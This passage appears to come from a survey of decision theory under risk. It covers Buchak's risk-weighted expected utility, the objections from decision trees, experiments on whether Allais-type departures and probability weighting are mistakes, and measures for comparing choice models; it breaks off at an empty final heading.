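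She compares this to the distribution of goods in a society, where one might take $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off, but not the other way round. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, describes the philosopher John Rawls's maximin rule, which judges a society by its worst-off members, as an extreme form of rank-dependent weighting. Setting r(p) = 0 for every p below 1 in Buchak's theory gives the same rule for one person's lotteries. One weakness of the comparison is that the worst-off members of a society exist alongside the best-off, while only one of a person's possible futures will happen. The independence axiom is usually defended on the ground that only one outcome will happen.

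### The objection from decision trees

The most widely discussed objection to giving up independence concerns choices made in stages. Consider someone with r(p) = p² for whom $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, so that u(0) = 0, u($1 million) = 1 and u($5 million) = 2. The tickets below follow the version of Allais's problem in Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*. Someone draws one of 100 tickets and announces whether its number is above 11:

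- **Tickets 12 to 100:** the person receives $1 million and has nothing to decide.
- **Tickets 1 to 11:** the person chooses between two options.
  - **Safe:** $1 million, whichever ticket it is.
  - **Risky:** $5 million with tickets 2 to 11, and nothing with ticket 1.

Before the draw, the person considers which option to choose if the ticket is low. Planning to take the safe option guarantees $1 million, which has a value of 1. Planning to take the risky option gives a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. The risky plan's value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1, or 0.9901, so the person plans to take the safe option.

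Then they learn that the ticket is low. The safe option is still worth 1. The risky option now offers 10 chances in 11 of $5 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. So the person abandons the plan and gambles, although they had foreseen that the ticket might be low.

An expected-utility maximizer never does this. The 89 high tickets contribute the same amount to both plans, so the better plan always contains the better option for the low tickets. With these utilities, the maximizer would plan to gamble and then gamble.

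A risk-weighting person facing the same tree might refuse free information. Suppose they can either commit to an option now or first learn whether the ticket is low. Committing to the safe option is worth 1. If they learn first, they will gamble on a low ticket, so the whole arrangement is worth only 0.9901. They would therefore turn down the information, and even pay a little to avoid it. By contrast, the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an expected-utility maximizer never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding.

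Critics take this as a sign that the preferences are irrational, since a person who follows them works against their own plans. The economist Peter Hammond developed this objection into a general proof in 1988. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the result as showing that anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility will either be inconsistent over time or fail to judge choices purely by their consequences.

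### Three replies

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means making the best plan and sticking to it. A resolute person plans to play safe and does so on learning that the ticket is low. They never lose by learning more, because they can ignore what they learn. The difficulty is that if only what can still happen counts, the risky option is now worth 1.65 and the safe one 1, so the person has to turn down the better option to keep a plan made in a situation that no longer exists.

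A sophisticated chooser, like Beth with her detour around the donut store, foresees the change of mind and chooses the best plan they can carry through. In the ticket example, a sophisticated person commits to the safe option if they can, and otherwise expects to end up gambling. This removes the inconsistency between plan and action, but the rest of the objection stands, because the person will still pay to restrict their own options or to avoid free information. A defender can answer that this is sensible for someone who expects to act against the plan they now think best.

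The argument for inconsistency depends on evaluating the branch for low tickets as if the rest of the tree had never existed. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina rejected this step because it assumes, as expected utility maximizers do, that outcomes which didn't happen are irrelevant. His example is a mother who has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. When the daughter wins, the son asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing to giving the treat away outright. She refuses because he has already had his chance. She is taking into account the risk that the children have run, and few people would call her inconsistent.

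Someone who reasons like this takes the safe option after learning that their ticket is low and, unlike the resolute chooser, prefers it. But the example works because fairness between two children depends on the chances each had. It is harder to see why someone with a low ticket should care that a high one would have won them $1 million. Machina's reply shows that the objection relies on a principle close to independence. The objection therefore can't be neutral proof of that axiom, though the reply doesn't show that the principle is false.

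These replies also matter to anyone inferring r from choices made in stages. Suppose that a resolute person with r(p) = p² takes the safe option in the tree, and that the analyst already knows their utilities. An analyst who evaluates the branch alone will miss that the person is following a plan, and will conclude that r(10/11) is at most 0.5. If r is a power function, that implies an exponent of at least 7.3, which is extreme caution. Someone with that exponent would accept less than a dollar in place of a coin toss for $100, whereas this person would want $25.

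### Keeping the risk function

If r expresses how a person wants to pursue their ends, an analyst has to estimate it separately from u and keep it when acting on the person's behalf. To separate the two, the analyst has to ask about the right lotteries. Someone with u(x) = √x and r(p) = p values a coin toss between $100 and nothing at $25, and so does someone with u(x) = x and r(p) = p². These two people agree on every lottery that offers a single prize or nothing, but the first values a coin toss between $100 and $200 at about $146 and the second values it at $125. Buchak proved that an analyst who knows all of a person's preferences can determine r exactly, and u up to scale and origin, if those preferences satisfy her axioms.

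The patient with back pain, who was indifferent between the pain and a gamble with a 90% chance of full health, shows how keeping r differs from correcting for it. Suppose further questions have established that r(p) = p² and that loss aversion plays no part. The utility of back pain is then r(0.9), or 0.81. Three advisers consider two operations. The first assumed expected utility from the start. The second and third both use 0.81, but the second treats r as a bias and drops it before calculating what is best, while the third keeps it.

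| Adviser | Utility of back pain | 85% full health, 15% death | 50% full health, 45% no change, 5% death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes expected utility | 0.90 | 0.85, so refuse | 0.905, so accept |
| Estimates r, then discards it | 0.81 | 0.85, so accept | 0.865, so accept |
| Estimates r and keeps it | 0.81 | 0.72, so refuse | 0.78, so refuse |

The adviser who discards r recommends an operation with a 15% risk of death to a patient who will not accept more than 10%. The adviser who assumes expected utility gets this case right, as the patient sees it, because the operation has the same form as the original question, but gets the operation with three possible results wrong. A model can reproduce a person's answers to one kind of question and still lead to advice they would reject on another, so an adviser who wants to respect the patient's attitude to risk needs r.

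To apply r to new risks, an adviser has to know which risks the person regards as belonging together, because the formula depends on the lottery as a whole. Someone with u(x) = x and r(p) = p² turns down a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $200, because its value is −$25. But 100 such tosses pay $5,000 on average with little chance of an overall loss, and the same formula gives the series a value of about $4,150. The adviser would therefore refuse all the tosses when applying r to each one, but accept them all when applying it to the series.

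It is also unclear whether a single risk function, r, should apply to all of a person's choices, a question Armendt discusses in *On Risk and Rationality*. A person might accept long odds with spending money but take no risks with their health. An adviser who measured r with small bets and applied it to surgery would then misrepresent the patient's preferences as badly as one who ignored r.

Other models would require an adviser to respect different features of a person's preferences. If regret theory is right, a good recommendation depends on whether the person will find out what the rejected option would have paid. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, an adviser can change which option is better for a patient just by raising the patient's expectations.

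Even on this view, some departures from expected utility are not preferences to respect. Buchak's r never falls as the probability rises, so her theory can't justify choosing an option that another one stochastically dominates. It also can't justify giving different answers to the same question when it is worded differently. Her defence covers people who understand the probabilities and still want the worst cases to count for more. It is an empirical question how many of the people whose choices look this way would stand by them on reflection.

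## Are the departures mistakes?

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage a version of his questions. Savage's theory of rational choice included a form of the independence axiom, but his answers violated it. On reflection, he concluded that he had made an error and changed his answers to fit the axiom. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

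If people generally respond as Savage did, an analyst who corrects their choices is applying a standard they accept, but if they side with Allais, the analyst is overruling them. Experimenters have tried to find out which is true by asking people to reconsider their answers, and by looking for the same departures in tasks where these could only be errors.

### Asking people to reconsider

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's questions. People who had violated the independence axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for violating it. When everyone answered again, violating the axiom was still the most common response.

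This test rests on the idea that the better people understand a sound principle, the more they will follow it (Stanovich and West, 1999, *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*). By that standard, the result counts against independence. But the choices were hypothetical, and 29 people are too few for much statistical analysis.

Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück later ran the same test with 147 people and real payments. At first 41% violated the axiom, split about equally between Allais's direction and the opposite one. After participants read the arguments, the share was still about 41%, but 50 people gave Allais's combination of answers and only 11 gave the reverse. Of the 60 people who first violated the axiom, 53% obeyed it after reading the case for doing so. Of the 87 who first obeyed it, 36% switched to Allais's combination after reading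 his defence of it.

Both arguments persuaded many people. The result is lopsided partly because the study gave nobody a defence of the reverse combination to read. Still, people mostly abandoned that combination when given a reason to, so an analyst has fairly good grounds for treating it as a mistake. Allais's combination is harder to dismiss, because some people adopted it only after thinking about the question.

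Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a more favourable result for the independence axiom in 2022 by starting with the rule instead of the choices. Participants first decided, with money at stake, which general rules they wanted their choices to satisfy, and then chose between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each choice that broke a rule they had picked, and let them change the choice, give up the rule, or keep both. About 83% wanted their choices to satisfy independence, and 75% of these people then violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34% of the violators changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule.

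Out of every 100 participants, about 62 endorsed the axiom but broke it. Roughly 21 of them changed their choices to follow it, 10 dropped the axiom and the other 31 did neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are mainly mistakes. Participants were also less willing to adopt control rules that had no particular appeal, which suggests they weren't just agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered. But half of those 62 left the conflict unresolved, and their preferences are hard to determine.

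The two designs may give different results because independence sounds better as a general rule than in a particular case. Someone can readily agree that a shared outcome shouldn't affect a choice, and then find that they do care about giving up a sure $1 million. Unlike an abstract statement, a concrete argument shows people what they would be giving up, but it may also lead them to defer to whoever wrote it.

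A person's refusal to revise their choices isn't clear evidence of a considered preference either, because they may not have followed the argument for independence. Someone who does want to obey independence can make the two choices in the common-consequence pair consistent by taking the riskier option both times or the safer option both times. To correct the answers, an analyst has to know which choice the person would change, and only a few experiments record that.

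### Lotteries without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, took the risk out of lotteries to see whether the usual departures would disappear. Participants were shown a description of 100 boxes, for instance 90 that held $25 and 10 that held nothing. Under one payment rule, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents, which is an ordinary lottery with a 90% chance of $25. Under the other, it paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Oprea calls this version the lottery's deterministic mirror.

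A person may prefer a sure $20 to the lottery because they dislike risk, but preferring it to the mirror means giving up $2.50.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, with the order of the two sets randomized. In ten of the tasks, which offered chances between 10% and 90% of winning or losing $25, participants chose between the boxes and sure amounts that rose in $1 steps. The other two tasks measured loss aversion. Half of the boxes held a loss of $10 or $15, the other half a gain that rose in $2 steps, and the alternative was $0. With a loss of $10 and a gain of $12, the mirror pays a certain $1, so turning it down forfeits $1 and avoids no risk.

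The lotteries produced the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, as expected, and so did the mirrors. Participants overvalued mirrors of lotteries with a small chance of winning and undervalued mirrors of those with a large chance, and did the reverse for losses. Averaged across tasks, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. The median difference between a participant's answers to a lottery and to its mirror was zero in every task.

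People who departed more on average in lotteries also tended to depart more in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classified 82% of participants as showing the pattern in mirrors. Only 14% were classified as showing it in lotteries alone, as people would if it came purely from attitudes to risk.

Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea thinks people avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly and settle for a rough impression of the value. In a version with university students and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was weaker under both payment rules. The pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, but loss aversion was only 54% as strong in mirrors.

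Oprea concludes that probability weighting and loss aversion are largely errors caused by the difficulty of valuing lotteries, and that policymakers shouldn't treat them as part of what people want. He allows that people have genuine preferences about risk, and that some of the extra loss aversion in lotteries may reflect them.

This conclusion is compatible with prospect theory. *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) notes that Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They also based the value function on riskless perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature relative to what they are used to. Finding the same distortions in mirrors therefore supports their theory as a description of behaviour. Wakker adds that Oprea uses "preference" only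 for what is good for a person, whereas most economists use it for whatever people choose. Many readers missed this and took the experiment as a refutation of prospect theory. Wakker thinks it supports correcting choices for bias, as he and Bleichrodt proposed in health economics.

### How noise can bend a probability

According to theories of noisy perception, people undervalue a certain $22.50 because they form an imprecise impression of the stated number and then adjust that impression towards what they would normally expect. This is sensible for anyone with an unreliable instrument. If a bathroom scale shows a reading far above a person's usual weight, the reading is more likely to be too high than too low.

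Suppose someone's impression of a stated probability is only as precise as a count of wins in 10 random draws from the lottery. Suppose also that their past experience counts for as much as 5 more draws, 2 of which were wins. Their best estimate of the probability is then the total wins divided by 15. A 10% chance gives 1 win in 10 draws on average, so the average estimate is (1 + 2)/15 = 0.20. A 90% chance gives 9 wins on average, so the average estimate is (9 + 2)/15 = 0.73. The next table adds a person with a noisier impression, equivalent to only 5 draws, and the weights Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992.

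| Stated probability | Average estimate, 10 draws | Average estimate, 5 draws | 1992 weight for gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The numbers of draws are invented, so the close match in the second column is not evidence for this explanation. But the example shows how a single mechanism can raise small probabilities and lower large ones in someone who has no particular attitude to risk. Unlike prospect theory, the mechanism also predicts that a person will answer the same question differently on different occasions, because the estimate of a 10% chance would be 0.13 if the 10 draws contained no wins and 0.27 if they contained two. People with noisier impressions should therefore be more inconsistent and also show stronger probability weighting. Oprea found this association in both lotteries and mirrors. Departures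 were also larger among people who answered quickly and those who did badly on puzzles that people tend to get wrong when they answer hastily.

This version fails at the ends of the scale, where it turns an impossible outcome into a 13% chance and a certain one into an 80% chance. One way to fix this is to assume that the noise affects the logarithm of the odds. If the person shrinks the log odds by 40% towards even odds, a 10% chance feels like 21%, a 1% chance like 6% and a 99% chance like 94%, while 0 and 1 do not change. The curve is then steep near both ends and flatter in the middle, as in prospect theory.

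Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford applied the same reasoning to sums of money. A person who cares only about the average payout takes a coin toss over a sure amount if the prize is more than twice as large. Suppose noise makes them shrink the logarithm of the ratio between the two sums by a fifth. The prize must then be about 2.4 times the sure amount (2^(1/0.8) = 2.38) for them to favor the toss, so they will usually take a sure $45 over a coin toss for $100. The ratio is the same for $1 and for $10,000, so caution about small bets doesn't imply the absurd caution about large ones that Rabin derived from expected utility.

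Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people how sure they were of their answers and called the doubt cognitive uncertainty. In their account, people who doubt their calculation move their answer towards some default. If the default is $12.50, the middle of the range, and has a weight of 20%, they value a 10% chance of $25 at 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, and a 90% chance at $20.50. Enke and Graeber found that doubtful people respond too weakly to probabilities, and they also connect this insensitivity to errors in forecasting and in learning from evidence.

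A pull towards the middle can be explained with even fewer psychological assumptions. Pavlo Blavatskyy showed in 2007 that random error in valuations is enough, provided the valuations stay within the range of possible payments. Suppose that people value a lottery $5 too high or too low with equal probability, but never give an answer below $0 or above $25. They will value a 10% chance of $25 at either $7.50 or $0, which average $3.75, more than its expected payout of $2.50. They will value a 90% chance at either $17.50 or $25, which average $21.25, less than its expected payout of $22.50.

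If these accounts are right, probability weighting is a mistake for the purpose of giving advice, even when it is a reasonable response to the person's own limits. When someone's impression of a probability is noisy, adjusting it towards past experience reduces their average error. But an adviser who can use the stated probability exactly has no reason to make the same adjustment.

### Did the participants understand the boxes?

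Random error is also the basis of the main objection to Oprea's experiment. An inattentive participant who ticks a row at random will usually overvalue the 10% mirror, because most rows on the list are above $2.50. In a February 2025 critique, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argued that the experiment had confused many participants. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, attributed the results to measurement error from a confusing design.

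Before each set of tasks, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about how the boxes would pay, and had to retry each one until they got it right. Simonsohn reports on the research blog Data Colada that 75% made at least one error. Among the 25% who made none, the median valuation of each mirror was at or near its true value, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory. The critics also counted how many people gave answers that make no sense under any theory, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave such answers, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

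Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the objection depends on using medians. When he kept only the participants who had made no errors and compared means, the mirrors still showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. About 75% of the answers that missed the true value did so in the direction prospect theory predicts. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors remained about as strong.

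Oprea also disputes that the errors measure confusion. The questions were meant to teach the payment rules, and error rates on the relevant mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Fewer than half of the wrong answers about mirrors were ones a person would give after mistaking the mirror for a lottery. People who made more errors also showed larger departures in both lotteries and mirrors, whereas someone whose only problem was mistaking mirrors for lotteries would have valued the lotteries normally. Oprea infers that the errors mostly reflect low effort, which is part of his explanation for the departures.

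Simonsohn returned to the choice of statistic in *“Complexity” 2* (2025). For most of the mirrors, the median was exactly the same in all 150 new samples drawn from the data. Few people gave answers close to the means. For the 10% mirror, only about 3% did.

Both sides can be right about the numbers. For example, if 60% of people value the 10% mirror at its true $2.50 and 40% value it at $10, the median is $2.50 and the mean is $5.50. Most people who understood the instructions valued the mirrors correctly, and the rest erred mainly in the direction prospect theory predicts. The remaining question is why they made those errors.

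The direction of their errors is weak evidence. A person who picks any value between $0 and $25 with equal probability will miss in prospect theory's direction 90% of the time in tasks with a 10% or 90% chance, and 75% of the time in tasks with a 25% or 75% chance. Random ticking could therefore produce an imbalance of 75%. Carelessness could also produce the correlation, since a careless person is likely to be careless under both payment rules.

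Oprea could reply that careless answers are what he means by a response to difficulty. The remaining disagreement would then be about whether people in earlier experiments were just as careless. The comparison of 21% with 3% suggests they weren't. Simonsohn and Oprea agree that random error can look like probability weighting, and that experimenters have paid too little attention to it.

### Newer experiments

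Asking people to choose directly between two options avoids the problem with lists, because random answers push the results towards an even split instead of towards prospect theory. The first results from such choices conflict. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between simple pairs were nearly identical for mirrors and lotteries. Wu found large differences in his own experiment. According to Data Colada, Wu's participants gambled more readily on unlikely gains than on likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. But only about half took the lottery with a 10% chance, so his results don't fully match prospect theory.

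Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran the largest test so far, with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They mostly studied the common-ratio effect and caution about small bets, rather than the fourfold pattern. Their riskless tasks looked enough like the risky ones that some people would confuse them, so in the main experiment they checked each participant's understanding of every task. In other versions, they made the absence of risk much more prominent. Either way, people who understood that a task involved no risk showed far less of both patterns, while the patterns remained strong in the risky tasks.

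This undercuts the argument from mirrors for these two departures, since people who misread a riskless task will naturally treat it as a lottery. Bernheim and colleagues attribute the little similarity that remained to causes that don't imply any error in the risky choices. But their result doesn't show that the common-ratio effect is a preference, because McGranaghan and colleagues had explained the effect by random error in choices between lotteries. That error need not appear in riskless tasks.

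Bernheim and colleagues also tested whether low confidence is a good sign of error. It gave the opposite result from the mirrors, suggesting that people who *didn't* show the two patterns were making mistakes. This may be because people report low confidence for many reasons. Some are unsure whether a gamble will pay off, which doesn't make it a mistake to take it. Others find the options almost equally good, or think there is no clear right answer. In the risky tasks, people with low confidence responded more strongly to changes in the lotteries, whereas Enke and Graeber's account predicts a weaker response. Cognitive uncertainty may still help to predict behaviour, but an analyst can't assume that an unsure person would want their answer changed.

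Checking whether people misunderstood the facts is a more reliable method, and it gave no reason to regard caution about small bets or the common-ratio effect as errors. But it missed a substantial share of the objectively bad choices in riskless tasks. People can understand what is on offer and still choose badly, so a choice that passes the check may not express what the person values.

### Separating error from preference

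One could try to separate error from preference in each departure by subtraction. Suppose someone values the lottery with a 90% chance of $25 at $19, which is $3.50 below the average payout, and its mirror at $21, which is $1.50 below. The mirror's shortfall must be an error, so perhaps the remaining $2 of the lottery's shortfall is a genuine dislike of risk.

The calculation can overstate or understate error. If the person half-believed that the mirror was a lottery, some of the $1.50 reflects their preferences. If risk makes a problem harder to think about, some of the $2 is error. Oprea cites experiments by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and colleagues that support the second possibility. People overbid for an object 20 percentage points more often when its value was uncertain than when it was certain.

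Someone who values a mirror correctly may also still make mistakes in valuing a lottery. A careful person can calculate what a mirror is worth, but to value a lottery they must also decide how much they mind the risk. People who find that decision difficult may fall back on a rough impression, even if they are good at arithmetic. Telling people a lottery's average payout has little effect on how they value it. This could mean that they are expressing a firm preference, or that their difficulty was with something other than calculating the average.

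The case for correcting probability weighting would be strong if the weighting faded with practice or more reason to concentrate, and if the people with the steadiest answers showed the least of it. Oprea's data point this way. The case would be stronger still if people who saw their own inconsistent answers side by side wanted to change them. The case for respecting the weighting would be strong if it persisted among people who answer consistently, value mirrors correctly, and have read a good argument against it. Banki and colleagues' most careful participants valued mirrors correctly, but nobody had shown them an argument against the weighting.

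If noisy perception pulls probabilities towards the middle of the scale, people will overvalue long shots as well as undervalue near certainties. That pull can't explain someone like Buchak's cautious person with r(p) = p², who gives every chance of doing better less than its full weight. If a person stopped overvaluing long shots as their answers became steadier, but stayed cautious about likely gains, noisy perception would explain the overvaluation well and the caution poorly. An analyst could then correct for the overvaluation and keep the caution.

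Loss aversion needs a different test, because an analyst can't learn how bad a real loss would feel from a mirror that never pays less than zero. Someone may turn down a certain $1 out of confusion and still hate losing money. A useful test would compare how much people suffer after a loss with how much their choices implied they would. If they got over the loss faster than they had expected, an adviser would have reason to give loss aversion less weight.

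How much evidence an analyst needs depends on what they will do with the answer. Bernheim and colleagues argue that when someone overrules a free choice because they judge it to be a mistake, wrongly labelling a sound choice as a mistake is worse than missing a real one. For the patient with back pain who refuses any operation with more than a 10% risk of death, that is a reason not to recommend one with a 20% risk based on experiments with boxes of money. But a health service that has to put some number on back pain can't wait for evidence that strong.

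## Which model best predicts human choices

An analyst who wants to correct someone's bias or respect their attitude to risk first needs a model that describes it accurately. A close fit to past choices is weak evidence of accuracy, because the model may have fitted the person's random mistakes and may predict their next choice badly. Researchers therefore fit a model to part of the data and measure its prediction errors on the rest. In tenfold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts, predict each part using parameters fitted to the other nine, and average the errors.

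This procedure exposes models that have fitted noise, but it does not show how low the error rate could have been, which one needs to know to judge a model's error. It also does not show whether the model would have predicted just as well if people had behaved quite differently. A very flexible model might have, in which case its success reveals little about how people choose.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

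Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a model's error with the lowest error that anyone could achieve from the same information:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment by Adrian Bruhin and colleagues, in which 179 students in Zurich gave certainty equivalents for 50 two-outcome lotteries. The naive rule predicts that everyone will name the lottery's average payout. To find the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table, which predicts the average of the other answers to the same lottery. Even the table's predictions have some error, because students value the same lottery differently.

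The mean squared error was 103.81 for the naive rule and 65.58 for the table. Expected utility with a power function had an error of 99.67, so its completeness was (103.81 − 99.67) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 11%. Cumulative prospect theory had an error of 67.38 and a completeness of 95%. The fitted exponent for expected utility was 0.98, so its predictions were almost identical to the naive rule's. A single exponent can't represent people who overvalue long shots and undervalue near certainties.

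Fudenberg and colleagues warn that the 95% figure applies to this set of lotteries and might not hold for more complicated ones. The figure also doesn't show that the weights are preferences, since a model can predict answers well regardless of what causes them.

Flexibility has to be measured separately. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) generated 100 imaginary sets of certainty equivalents for the 25 lotteries that involved only gains. The values were random, except that each had to lie between the lottery's two prizes and no lottery could be valued below one it dominated. They then fitted each model to each set and divided its error by the naive rule's error. A model's restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. It is near 0 for a model that can fit almost any set and near 1 for one that rarely improves on the naive rule.

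Their version of prospect theory has one parameter for the curvature of the value function and two for the bend and height of the weighting function. The table shows the effect of fixing some of these parameters.

| Parameters left free | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Curvature and bend | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Bend and height | 0.91 | 0.49 |
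| All three | 0.95 | 0.29 |

With all three parameters free, prospect theory removed 71% of the naive rule's error on random data and 95% on real data, so much, but not all, of its success on these lotteries comes from flexibility. Its restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41 when Fudenberg and colleagues slightly varied how they drew the random data, so comparing versions of the theory is more informative than the exact figure. Adding the curvature parameter to the two weighting parameters raises completeness by only 0.04 and lowers restrictiveness by 0.20, which suggests that most of the theory's predictive power here comes from the weighting function.

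Analysts often have no data with which to fit a model, so they use published parameters instead, as health economists did when they corrected the standard gamble. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, measured how much completeness is lost this way. She drew parameters from the range that earlier studies support and scored the predictions on the same Zurich lotteries without fitting. Cumulative prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility 85% and Gul's disappointment aversion 3%. Expected utility kept the largest share, but its fitted completeness was already low. If the fitted figures were 0.95 for prospect theory and 0.18 for expected utility, as in the table, the figures without fitting would be about 0.63 and 0.15.

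### Scoring theories by compression

Completeness and restrictiveness don't settle which model to use when one model is more complete and another more restrictive. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility in a single score. If a model gives an answer the probability p, a code based on the model can record that answer in −ln p units, so a model that makes people's answers probable allows a short record. The score adds a charge for flexibility:

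description length = −ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting parameters) + complexity

Researchers calculate a model's complexity by fitting it separately to every data set the experiment could have produced, adding up the probabilities that each fit gives its own data set, and taking the natural logarithm of the sum. A model with no adjustable parameters has a complexity of 0, because its probabilities add up to 1. A model that could fit each of a million possible data sets perfectly has a complexity of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. Recording one of a million equally likely data sets without a model also takes about 13.8 units, so the perfect fit doesn't make the record any shorter.

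The usual criteria penalize models by a fixed amount per parameter, which can be misleading. Cueva simulated noisy answers from expected utility and from Yaari's dual theory, each with two parameters. When expected utility had generated the data, the usual criteria identified it only 48% of the time, because the dual theory is flexible enough to imitate it. Cross-validation identified it 68% of the time, and description length 99%.

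Cueva then compared ten models for each of the Zurich students separately. Full prospect theory has a complexity of 17.13, against 5.63 for a model with a straight value function and a single weighting parameter. To offset this difference over 50 answers, full prospect theory has to make each answer about 26% more probable on average. The Akaike criterion, which adds a fixed penalty for each parameter, would require only 6%. By description length, 86 of the 179 students were best described by the one-parameter weighting model, 56 by a two-parameter weighting model, 15 by full prospect theory and 11 by expected utility. Under cross-validation, full prospect theory performed best for 78 students and expected utility for 7.

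The choice between these results depends partly on the analyst's purpose. Description length did well in simulations where one of the candidate models was true, but real people may follow none of them. An analyst who only wants to predict a student's next answer has some reason to trust cross-validation, which tests that kind of prediction. The complexity penalty in description length also depends on the range of values the analyst allows for each parameter, and on a lower limit for noise, without which the penalty would be infinite. But both methods assign most students to a model with probability weighting, and very few to expected utility.

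### Does rank matter?

All these tests used lotteries with two outcomes, which are a poor way to find out whether people weight outcomes by rank. For lotteries with two gains, the rule Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 gives the same values as the cumulative formula, and the two differ once a lottery has a third prize.

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, designed a direct test of the theory. They used a lottery with prizes X, Y and Z, where X is at first the largest and Z is the smallest. They raised Y by a few dollars and measured how far Z must fall to leave the person as well off as before. This "equalizing reduction" measures the weight of Y relative to the weight of Z. They then lowered X to a point between Y and Z and repeated the measurement. Expected utility predicts the same equalizing reduction, because Y, Z and all the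 probabilities are unchanged. Cumulative prospect theory predicts a different one, because Y is now the largest prize instead of the second largest.

Suppose that X has a probability of 40% and Y and Z have 30% each. On the 1992 estimates:

- While X is the best prize, the weight of Y is w(0.7) − w(0.4) = 0.53 − 0.37 = 0.16.
- Once Y is the best prize, its weight is w(0.3) = 0.32.
- The weight of Z is 1 − w(0.7) = 0.47 in both cases.

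If the value function is roughly linear over these sums, a $5 increase in Y offsets a $1.76 cut in Z before the change in rank and a $3.41 cut after it. Participants should easily notice a difference of that size.

Bernheim and Sprenger found no evidence that the relative weights were even modestly sensitive to rank. Standard versions of cumulative prospect theory imply a percentage change about ten times as large as the one they observed. In an earlier version of the paper, *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2019), they estimated the changes at between −3% and +3%.

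A nearly linear weighting function would also produce this result, since rank makes no difference if w(p) = p. Bernheim and Sprenger ruled that out by changing the probabilities instead of the ranks, which shifted the relative weights in a strongly nonlinear way. As Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) explain in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, cumulative prospect theory therefore needs linear weighting to fit the answers when ranks change, but highly nonlinear weighting to fit them when probabilities change.

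Defenders of the theory, including Mohammed Abdellaoui and Peter Wakker, replied that the procedure had captured a shortcut rather than people's preferences. X stays the same when Y and Z change, so a participant can ignore X and trade Y against Z. Someone who does this will not respond to a change in X's rank. The defenders reported that rank dependence reappeared with procedures meant to prevent the shortcut. Kahneman and Tversky had themselves suggested in 1979 that people cancel whatever two options have in common, so the reply fits the original theory quite well. But if people cancel shared outcomes whenever they notice them, the cumulative formula can predict less, because an analyst must first know how people will see the options.

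The result doesn't support the 1979 version of prospect theory either, because that version predicts choices of dominated lotteries, which Bernheim and Sprenger did not find. They suggest that people are averse to complexity, and that the attraction of a sure thing is a special case of this aversion. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, show which axioms lead to a model of this kind. In the model's simplest form, the value of a lottery is its expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on the number of different prizes.

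A small penalty for having two possible outcomes is enough to produce the common-ratio effect. Set u(0) = 0, u(3,000) = 0.78 and u(4,000) = 1, and subtract 0.05 from the value of any option with two possible outcomes. The sure 3,000 is worth 0.78 and the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, so the person takes the sure amount. After both chances are divided by four, each option has two outcomes, so the penalty no longer affects the choice. Before the penalty, the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.20 and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.195, so the person now takes the chance of 4,000.

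The same cost would distort the standard gamble, which always compares a simple option with a more complex one. If the cost is 0.05, a patient who is indifferent between back pain and a 90% chance of full health gives back pain a utility of 0.85. The correction for probability weighting and loss aversion gave 0.65. Both models explain why the uncorrected figure of 0.90 may be too high, but the first lowers it by 0.05 and the second by 0.25.

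### Ten thousand choice problems

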